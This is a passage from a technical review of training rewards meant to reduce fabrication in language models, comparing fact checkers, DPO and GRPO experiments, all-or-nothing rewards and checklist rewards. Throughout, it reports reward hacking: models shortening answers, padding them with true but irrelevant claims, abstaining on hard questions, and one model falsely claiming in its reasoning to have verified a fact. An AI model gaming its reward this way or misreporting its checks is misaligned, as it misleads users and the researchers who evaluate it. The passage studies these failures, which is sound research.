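$$A_j=\frac{\gamma_j R-\mu}{s}$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the unpenalised scores in a group of consultations about the same case. Suppose R is 0.8, μ is 0.7 and s is 0.1. An acceptable turn has an advantage of +1. If the model repeats a question it has already asked, and the factor for repetition is 0.1, that turn gets −6.2 while the others keep their +1. When Dou and colleagues instead rewarded only the outcome, the model asked more and more redundant questions. A repetition penalty on the whole consultation stopped this but made the questioning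 much less logical. The penalty on individual turns avoided most of both problems.

A fact checker could also supply the factor γ_j, so that an invented dose in the third turn would count against that turn. Baichuan-M3 does not do this. The faults it lists for consultations include repetition, safety risks and stiff phrasing, while the claim checker belongs to a separate branch of training for health advice. A later stage merges the specialised models into one, which may carry some of the factual training over to consultations, but Dou and colleagues measured hallucination only on HealthBench answers, not in the simulated consultations.

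This leaves open how factual rewards affect the way errors develop over a conversation. If a model has falsely told a user that Tarrow was knighted and the user asks what for, it can invent a reason or withdraw the claim. A withdrawal contains few checkable facts, so a reward for detail gives it little credit. A model that tends to agree with users may also abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. The best reply might be to ask which Edwin Tarrow the user means, but that question earns no factual credit until a later reply uses the answer.

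Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing a fabrication, a conversation with ten replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. In real conversations the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the model generates each reply from a context that includes its earlier ones. This may decrease or increase the total number of fabrications, depending on whether training has taught the model to correct its earlier statements or to stay consistent with them.

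## Long-answer experiments with claim-by-claim rewards

Researchers have tested claim-by-claim rewards mostly on single long answers, such as a biography or an explanation of a medical condition. The effect of the reward is easier to see in these answers because no earlier turns influence them. The reward comes from an automatic fact checker, so training can reinforce the checker's mistakes.

### How a fact checker scores an answer

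An automated fact checker scores each answer claim by claim. A language model extracts the claims, a search program looks for evidence on each one in Wikipedia or on the web, and a language model judges each claim against that evidence.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues built to check biographies, uses Wikipedia as its evidence. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, extracts the claims, and a second model reads the retrieved passages and labels each claim true or false. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies, but much less well for an answer about the causes of a war.

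SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims on any topic against Google Search. After extracting claims, it adds a step that rewrites vague references, so that "he" becomes a name, and another that discards claims not worth checking. The version Bang and colleagues describe uses GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced VeriScore as an improvement on both. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state with the details needed to identify it, and excludes advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It found about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and checks it against the titles and snippets of up to ten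 results.

SAFE and VeriScore both combine precision with an estimate of completeness:

$$P=\frac{F}{T},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F and T are again the numbers of supported and total claims, and K is the number of supported claims needed for a complete answer. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to similar questions. If K is 30, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.60. *Only Say What You Know* still used this score in 2026, with GPT-5 as the language model. Chen and colleagues consider K too arbitrary and report precision and the number of supported claims separately.

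### How far the checkers agree with people

Human checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography, and two freelancers agreed on 88–96% of the labels, depending on which system had written the text. They then compared several automatic checkers with the human scores:

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
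| Llama with retrieved passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| The same, plus a test based on word probabilities | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

The paper's reported error rate of under 2% comes from choosing the best checker for each system. No single checker stays under 2% for all three systems. The figure also applies to an average over many biographies, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than Llama did, but most of its mistakes came from accepting unsupported claims. A reward depends on the score of each answer, so errors that cancel in an average can still change which answers training reinforces.

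For VeriScore, three people judged claims against the search results. All three agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they had in common. Across all 320 claims, people judged 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category, so an unsupported claim is usually one that the search did not settle. If the only record of Edwin Tarrow's appeal were in a printed law report, a reward based on VeriScore would discourage a model from giving the appeal's true date as well as invented ones.

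The same researchers asked three people to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. SAFE had extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and had split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims. A reward based on such a list would count the same fact several times. The comparison somewhat favours VeriScore, though. The raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to exclude, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's filtering step to save money. They also report that this step sometimes discards verifiable claims.

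The choice of evidence affects counts of unsupported claims more than counts of supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Claims extracted | All | All, then rewritten and filtered | Verifiable events and states |
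| Score | Precision | F₁@K | F₁@K |
| Typical errors | Unresolved pronouns, unsupported claims accepted | Trivial or overlapping claims | True claims rejected when the search finds too little |

All three are slow for use during training. With GPT-4 and no parallel processing, Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims for SAFE, and the fixed instructions for its two extra steps alone cost about $1.70. VeriScore is cheaper, but *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that it needs about 60 model calls and searches, which take around 100 seconds, for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims.

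### Training on pairs ranked by factual score

A slow checker is less of a problem if it only has to score a fixed set of answers before training begins. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, using FActScore as the checker and DPO for training. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They paired each biography with every other one of the same person and marked the one with the higher precision as preferred. This gave 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in all. They did the same with six answers to each of 900 medical questions.

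They also tested a ranking method that needs no evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. They used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in the claim. In each pair, they preferred the long answer whose claims had the higher average confidence.

The results for Llama 2 on people and medical conditions kept out of training were:

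| Training | Biographies: supported / unsupported claims | Precision | Medical: supported / unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Human preferences (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO on FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

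Ranking by precision alone did not make these answers less detailed. Training on FActScore pairs raised the number of supported claims per biography by about five compared with imitation. Training on confidence pairs removed about as many errors from the biographies but added no supported claims.

Llama-2-Chat is a more relevant starting point for dialogue models because it had already been trained on human preferences. DPO on FActScore pairs then raised its precision from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. These gains are smaller, but they show that factual training can still help after preference training. *FLAME* (2024) reports that DPO on factual pairs also made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

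Since FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, Tian and colleagues paid people to check a sample of answers from Llama 1. The human-rated accuracy of biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. Medical answers also improved, by 17.6 points in the human ratings, but FActScore overstated that gain by about half, at 27.2 points.

The models also changed in ways the ranking did not measure. GPT-4 rated the model trained for factuality as less conversational than the imitation-trained one on 31 of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. In one example, a biography listed accurate facts in no natural order. All the test subjects had Wikipedia pages, and the people among them were well known, so the experiment does not show how the method would affect an answer about someone like Tarrow.

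### A separate reward for each statement

A DPO pair records which answer was more accurate overall, but not where the errors were. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) instead attaches a reward to each statement. Its method, reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), works online, and the model being trained also checks its own facts. The model splits its answer into sentences and then into statements, compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and rates from 1 to 5 how much the statement helps to answer the question.

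The training program converts these labels into numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correct statement has a value of 0.2, or 0.1 if the answer hedges it with a word such as "possibly". A wrong statement has a value of −2.2, or −2.0 if hedged, and one that the evidence does not settle has −1.8. A matching algorithm finds the statement in the original text, and its last token receives the reward

$$r_{\text{truth}}=f\cdot|g|$$

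where f is the value for truth and g a value for importance, which runs from −0.1 for a useless statement to 1.2 for one that answers the question. At the end of each sentence there is a second reward, for information:

$$r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\!\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\;\textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big)$$

The sum includes every statement in the sentence, true or false. If a sentence contains one statement with an importance rating of 4, for which g is 1, the information reward is 0.83, and the total is 1.03 if the statement is correct and −1.37 if it is wrong. If omitting the sentence gives zero reward, including it raises the expected reward only when the statement has more than a 57% chance of being correct. A second statement of equal importance in the same sentence adds only 0.49 for information, so its threshold is 71%. Hedging a statement lowers the reward by 0.1 if the statement is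 correct and raises it by 0.2 if it is wrong, so hedging increases the expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is below two thirds.

This reward therefore encourages the model to state claims in which it has fairly high confidence, hedge those in a narrow middle range of confidence, and omit the rest. It is unclear how much the hedging values affected training, because the verification prompt printed in the paper offers only the labels "Correct", "Vague" and "Wrong", and its example labels a hedged statement "Correct".

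Wen, Lou and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles. They tested on other HotpotQA questions, a second question set and biographies, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the checker.

| Model | Average precision, three test sets | Biographies answered | Supported / unsupported claims per biography | Precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
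| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 84% | 17.6 / 12.5 | 48.7% |
| After RLFH | 68.6% | 79% | 17.3 / 11.0 | 55.8% |
| After training with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge | 67.9% | 96% | 6.8 / 2.8 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 73% | 20.9 / 23.1 | 46.7% |
| After RLFH | 66.8% | 59% | 17.5 / 15.5 | 52.3% |

Llama kept nearly all its supported facts when it judged itself. With Qwen as the judge, it reached slightly higher precision on biographies by leaving out more than 60% of those facts. This is the clearest case of reward hacking by brevity in these experiments, and it happened despite the reward for information. Qwen trained with RLFH also abstained more often. FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average, so some of Qwen's apparent gain may come from declining to write the hardest biographies.

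Rewarding individual statements improved precision. Llama's average precision was 64.7% with the same judgments added up into one reward per answer, 66.9% with one reward per sentence, and 68.6% with one per statement. The DPO method of Tian and colleagues, applied to the same model, reached 64.5%.

Wen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a model judging its own answers may approve errors that come from its own misconceptions. Retrieved evidence reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model still has to interpret the passages. Compared with human labels, their 72-billion-parameter evaluator overestimated the precision of InstructGPT and ChatGPT by about 4 points and underestimated that of PerplexityAI by 10. They did not report the same test for the small models that supplied the rewards.

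### Reasoning models and long answers

By 2025, developers were using online training to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested two of these against non-reasoning models from the same companies. They used six sets of questions that call for long factual answers and checked the answers with VeriScore. The win rate comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of each reasoning model's answers with its counterpart's.

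| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six question sets. QwQ stated more supported facts, but R1 stated fewer. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers on average, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have missed the rise in unsupported claims.

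Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and programming, which does not reward factual accuracy. The comparison cannot establish this, because the models differ in more than that training stage. R1 and QwQ also date from early 2025, so these figures do not describe current reasoning models.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues then tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to use its reasoning to make its answers more accurate, in work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used Llama 4 to write 7,000 training questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of them, the model produced ten answers each, guided by two handwritten examples of reasoning that recalls facts, expresses doubt about some of them and leaves out uncertain details. The researchers taught the model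 this format by training it to imitate the most precise of the ten answers. They then trained it online with GRPO on the other 4,000 questions, with four answers to each.

The reward for an answer in the right format is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb 1[\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}]$$

and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. VeriScore counts the claims in the final answer only, not in the reasoning. For the last term, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better. The prompt instructs it not to verify any facts. This is a preference reward that deliberately ignores truth, so that the checker alone scores accuracy and the judge can concentrate on whether the answer is useful.

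With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, a short answer with 5 supported claims out of 5 scores 5/6 + 0.01 × log 6, or 0.851. A long answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41 + 0.01 × log 31, or 0.766. The short answer therefore scores higher if the judge prefers neither answer to the reference. If the judge prefers only the long answer to the reference, the 0.1 bonus raises its score to 0.866, above the short answer's, despite its ten unsupported claims.

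The first term also implies a changing threshold for guessing. Suppose a model could add one more claim that has a probability c of being supported. The expected value of F/(T+1) rises exactly when

$$c>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

When an answer has 5 supported claims out of 5, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more than 83% likely to be supported. With 2 out of 10, the threshold is 18%. The reward therefore discourages guessing least on the subjects where the model is least accurate, which is the opposite of what a user asking about an obscure lawyer needs. A larger λ lowers the threshold. For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, it falls from 73% with λ = 0 to 65% with λ = 0.1.

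Online training also requires checking every new answer. The original VeriScore takes two minutes per answer, so checking 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days. Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds per answer by sending all the sentences of an answer to the extractor at once, running the searches simultaneously and judging the claims in batches. The checker still needed 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors, as many as the training itself, and generating answers took 8 more.

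### What the training achieved

The headline model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no separate term for detail. Averages over the six question sets were:

| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Imitation only | | | 55.9% | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0% |
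| Imitation, then DPO | | | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| **GRPO, precision and relevance (headline model)** | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

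The main model made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and about five more supported ones. GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly more often than the original's. Precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims in a typical biography still lacked support.

DPO reached almost the same precision, but its win rate was only 37.8%, 16.6 points below the headline model's. That gap reflects the relevance bonus as well as online training, because the DPO pairs were built from VeriScore's precision scores and answers of similar length, with no judge of relevance. GRPO trained on precision only is a fairer comparison with DPO, and its win rate was 43.5%. About 6 points of the gap are therefore associated with the switch to online training and 11 with the relevance bonus.

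For example, when asked about the Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the original model invented a founder, a precise founding date and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out the founder and the visits, gave only a year for the founding, and added the address, which the original had omitted. In its reasoning, however, it claimed to have "verified" the address before, although it had no search tool. No checker scored the reasoning, so the reward did not discourage this kind of fabrication there.

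### True facts that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for precision alone will shorten its answers. Their imitation-trained model became less detailed, with 17.5 supported claims against 23.5, but GRPO with precision as the only reward produced 30.0. The "+1" in the formula may have contributed to this higher count. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50 and ten out of ten score 0.91, so the first term gives longer answers a higher score when precision is equal.

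The problem in the online runs was irrelevance. Adding the detail term without the judge gave the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims in the table, so a developer who measured only facts would have chosen this model. But it also had the lowest win rate. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

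The reply about Leon Wildes, which named his profession and then turned to immigration law, is an extreme case. Suppose such a reply contains one true claim about him and 40 about the law. With λ = 0.01, it scores 41/42 + 0.01 × log 42, or 1.014, even if the judge rejects it. A direct answer with five true claims about Wildes scores 0.951 with the judge's bonus, and would need nine to score higher than the padded reply. For Tarrow, whose encyclopedia entry provides only a few facts, a bonus of 0.1 would not raise the direct answer's score above the padded reply's.

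The average results are better than this example suggests. Adding the bonus to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. GRPO compares only answers that the model produces, so training is unlikely to reinforce a padded reply that the model rarely writes. But the hack returned when the researchers increased λ to 0.1. Supported claims rose to 44.2, unsupported claims rose to 17.0, and the win rate fell below 50%. The right weights therefore depend on the questions, and researchers have to find them by experiment.

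All six sets consist mainly of factual questions, so the win rates do not settle whether graded rewards damage a model's general quality, as researchers who favour all-or-nothing scores argue they do.

### What separate checkers can establish

No person checked the answers in this experiment, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation and attribute to cost. They tried to reduce the resulting risk by using different models for training and evaluation. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims, and the small Llama-3.1 model judged relevance. For the final results, they used the original VeriScore, with its specially trained extractor and verifier, and GPT-4o to judge quality.

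This is good evidence against one kind of reward hacking. If the trained model had only learned phrasings that Llama-3.3-70B wrongly accepts, much of the gain should have disappeared with a different verifier. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o and the relevance bonus.

But both checkers follow the VeriScore procedure. They look for the same type of claim, search Google the same way, judge from short snippets and treat unsettled claims as unsupported. A falsehood that many websites repeat can pass both. A model can also raise both scores by replacing true but poorly documented facts with ones that are easy to find online. Precision would rise by more than truthfulness, and a second verifier using the same search results would not detect this.

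In Tian and colleagues' experiment, human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of the measured gain on medical questions, which gives some idea of how large such an effect can be. That experiment used a different automatic checker and an older model, so the same proportion may not hold for the 23-point gain here. Having people check 100 answers each from the original and trained models would cost about $800, at $4 per answer.

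## Long-answer experiments with other factual rewards

An answer with one false claim in ten still gets a precision score of 90%, and omissions don't lower the score. Researchers have tried replacing this score with a single verdict on the whole answer, a checklist of facts the answer should contain, or readings of the model's internal activations. These rewards differ in what they count as an error and in how they reward longer answers.

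### One verdict on the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. One wrong date therefore costs as much as ten inventions. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a program takes each prompt's reference answer, searches Google with it and stores up to ten web pages. It discards prompts with fewer than three pages.
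2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together, and looks for contradictions.
4. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty towards the original model.

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The checker evaluates each answer once instead of claim by claim, so training ran two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

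This check is more lenient than VeriScore's. The checker is told to give full marks to information that the documents neither confirm nor contradict, so the unsupported claim that Edwin Tarrow became a judge would pass. The stored pages also reflect what the reference answer discussed, so they are less likely to contradict a response about something else.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the reward on two Qwen3 reasoning models. The table's long-answer figure is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about mostly rare subjects. The short-answer figure is the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates the tested model's answers to general requests above those of a comparison model, with a correction for length.

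| Training | 8B: long | 8B: short | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: long | 4B: short | 4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

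The paper's introduction gives a different long-answer result for the 8B model, a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, because that result covers only biographies. The final evaluation was stricter than the training reward because it required support for each claim. The improvement therefore cannot come only from claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted.

The quality judge's ratings, from 0 to 10, served as a preference reward. Training on this reward alone slightly increased fabrication in long answers from both models. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

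### The pressure to write less

If each claim is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an extra claim can only lower the expected score, however likely it is to be true. A precision score can still rise when a reliable claim is added.

Even so, Binary RAR kept most of the correct detail. In the 8B model's biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were unsupported.

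The KL penalty helps to explain this. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, two answers that both earn a reward of 1 keep their original relative odds, whatever their length. Suppose the original model writes the 5-claim answer 20% of the time and the 20-claim answer 80% of the time. If training removes every flawed answer, the short version rises to 35% of what remains, which is a shift towards brevity but far from a collapse. The lenient check also helps, because it does not penalise details that the documents do not mention.

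The balance depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison, a coefficient of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this. Yet Chen, Asai and colleagues list 0.001 for their main 8B run, which lost less than a point on AlpacaEval. A coefficient that works in one run may therefore fail in another.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward that gave credit only if every factual sentence had support. The number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to 8.6 for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both models also covered less of the information the questions called for. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers.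 All-or-nothing scoring does not preserve detail by itself, and Binary RAR's result is probably due in large part to its lenient check and KL penalty.

### Full marks for "I don't know"

Binary RAR also gives a reward of 1 to an answer that admits ignorance, because such an answer contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured the effect on PopQA, which has short questions about people and things of varying fame, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" when unsure.

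Training reduced the 8B model's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% of PopQA questions and from 50.0% to 28.3% of GPQA questions. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these figures are percentage points, and the relative falls are 62% and 43%. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its correct answers fell much less than its wrong ones, from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt demanded a best guess, accuracy stayed within a point of the original on both sets, which indicates that the model had not lost the knowledge.

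The reward alone would favour abstaining on everything, because an abstention always earns 1, while an attempt earns 1 only if it is right. In the terms used by Bottman and Oblomkov, the ratio pr/b equals the model's success rate p, which is below 1 for any model that makes mistakes. The KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model close to the original. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, answers wrongly 85% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. In the exact solution with a weak penalty, the wrong answers disappear, while correct answers and abstentions keep their odds of two to one, so the model would answer correctly 67% of the time. A real model cannot achieve this on new questions, because it would have to recognise all its own errors. It abstains on some questions that it could have answered.

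### Whether a yes-or-no reward is better than a graded one

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that graded scores invite reward hacking. Their main evidence is that the 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward, a relative drop of 22.8%. The 4B model's score fell by 3.3 points, or 8%. They found that the 8B model trained with this reward tended to write true but irrelevant statements or safe generalities.

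The researchers' description of the VeriScore baseline doesn't mention a term for relevance or detail. The baseline follows the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who needed a relevance bonus to keep their model's win rate above 50%. The 22.8% drop is therefore weak evidence against graded rewards that include such a term. Binary RAR also had more time to reduce fabrication, because the researchers stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while other runs typically lasted 2,000.

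Their other comparisons do not isolate the effect of the yes-or-no format either. Answer quality still fell when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to scores of at least 0.5, and when the whole-answer checker rated answers from 0 to 10. Only a whole-answer check with a binary score avoided the loss. But an answer can pass the 0.5 threshold with almost half its claims unsupported, so they did not test a binary reward that checks claims separately and requires all of them to be correct.

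*Only Say What You Know* offers a fairer comparison because its VeriScore reward includes terms for both detail and relevance. The table gives VeriScore's F₁@K, averaged over five sets of long-answer questions.

| Model | Original | VeriScore with detail and relevance | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
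| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards give results less than one point apart for every model, and each does better on two models. Neither meaningfully improved the two smaller Qwen models.

This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F₁@K simplifies to 2F/(T+K), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. With their biography counts and an illustrative K of 20, the score would rise from 2 × 8.8/50, or 0.35, to 2 × 8.6/33.6, or 0.51. In the later comparison, Binary RAR raised the same model's biography score only from 39.90 to 40.05. The later experiment did not reproduce the original pattern of removing errors while keeping the facts, though differences in prompts, training settings or fact checkers could be responsible. On this evidence, a developer has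 little reason to prefer either reward, provided the graded one also rewards relevance.

### Marking the reliable steps in the reasoning

The same paper proposes calibration-aware generation, which uses factual scores to prepare training examples rather than to compute a reward. A reasoning model's intermediate steps may include several doubtful facts. The method trains the model to label each step by reliability and to build the answer from the reliable steps.

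To make the training examples, VeriScore checks the claims in each step. In the simplest version, a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer so that it depends only on reliable steps and adds nothing new. On 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns by imitation to produce both the labels and the revised answer, so it needs no fact checker when answering users. In an optional second stage, a smaller model writes its own answers, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of a larger model that has learned the method.

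Imitation alone raised the average score to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B, 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the second stage raised Qwen3-8B further, to 70.6. These scores are higher than those from either reward. A comparison method that taught Qwen3-8B to abstain scored only 30.2, because refusing a whole question also removes the facts the model knew.

When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the model's reasoning, its answers became longer, and the opposite change shortened them. Training without the labels lowered the 14B model's biography score from 54.7 to 48.1.

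This method had two advantages over the rewards in the comparison: GPT-5 wrote its target answers, and VeriScore supplied both its reliability labels and the final grades. The result suggests that good examples can compete with reinforcement learning on this task, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from GPT-5's rewriting.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

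A reward can also discourage short answers by giving credit for specific facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, KLCF, from researchers at Baidu. It aims to make a model state more of the facts it has already learned, without going beyond them.

Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which later scores new claims between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

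During training, a checker marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. With C, D and M for the three counts, the rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{recall}}=\frac{C}{C+D+M},\qquad R_{\mathrm{precision}}=\frac{C}{C+D},\qquad R_{\mathrm{truth}}=\text{average truthfulness score}$$

An answer that agrees with six items, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.86. The truth term covers the answer's other claims. The best-performing version gave the three terms weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. It also had a preference reward with a weight of 0.1, a length penalty and a term for correct formatting.

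The table shows what the parts contribute when training starts from Qwen2.5-14B, a base model without dialogue training. Recall on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles, is the recall used in F₁@K, with K = 32. The win rate is against the original model on LongFact, a set of general factual questions.

| Reward | Supported claims, biographies | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
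|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | n/a |
| Checklist terms only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
| Truth term only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |
| All three | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |

Training with the truth term alone gave the highest precision but lost almost half the recall. Training with the checklist alone kept the detail but did little to reduce fabrication. A judge still preferred the checklist-only model's answers 95% of the time, though win rates this high partly reflect the weak comparison model, a base model guided only by ten examples. For a model that already had dialogue training, KLCF raised biography precision more modestly, from 61.1% to 65.0%, while recall on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

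KLCF does no searches during training, so scoring one answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore or VeriScore in the same test. The preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse its results.

The checklist can contain only facts that the original model produced in its eight attempts. If none of those attempts mentioned Tarrow's 1964 appeal, the recall term would give no credit for mentioning it later. The standard truth term does not reward abstaining. An answer without claims scores zero on all three terms, so a fabricated claim scores higher if the truthfulness model gives it any credit. Because the truthfulness model judges claims without evidence, the policy may learn to write falsehoods that resemble the true claims in that model's training data.

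### A checklist of what the question needs

Wang and colleagues base their checklist on the question instead of the model's knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric, a list of the required and optional points for a good answer, using a source text where one exists. A third model merges the two lists, up to a limit of 25 points. If an answer covers r_c of r_t required points and o_c of o_t optional ones, its coverage is

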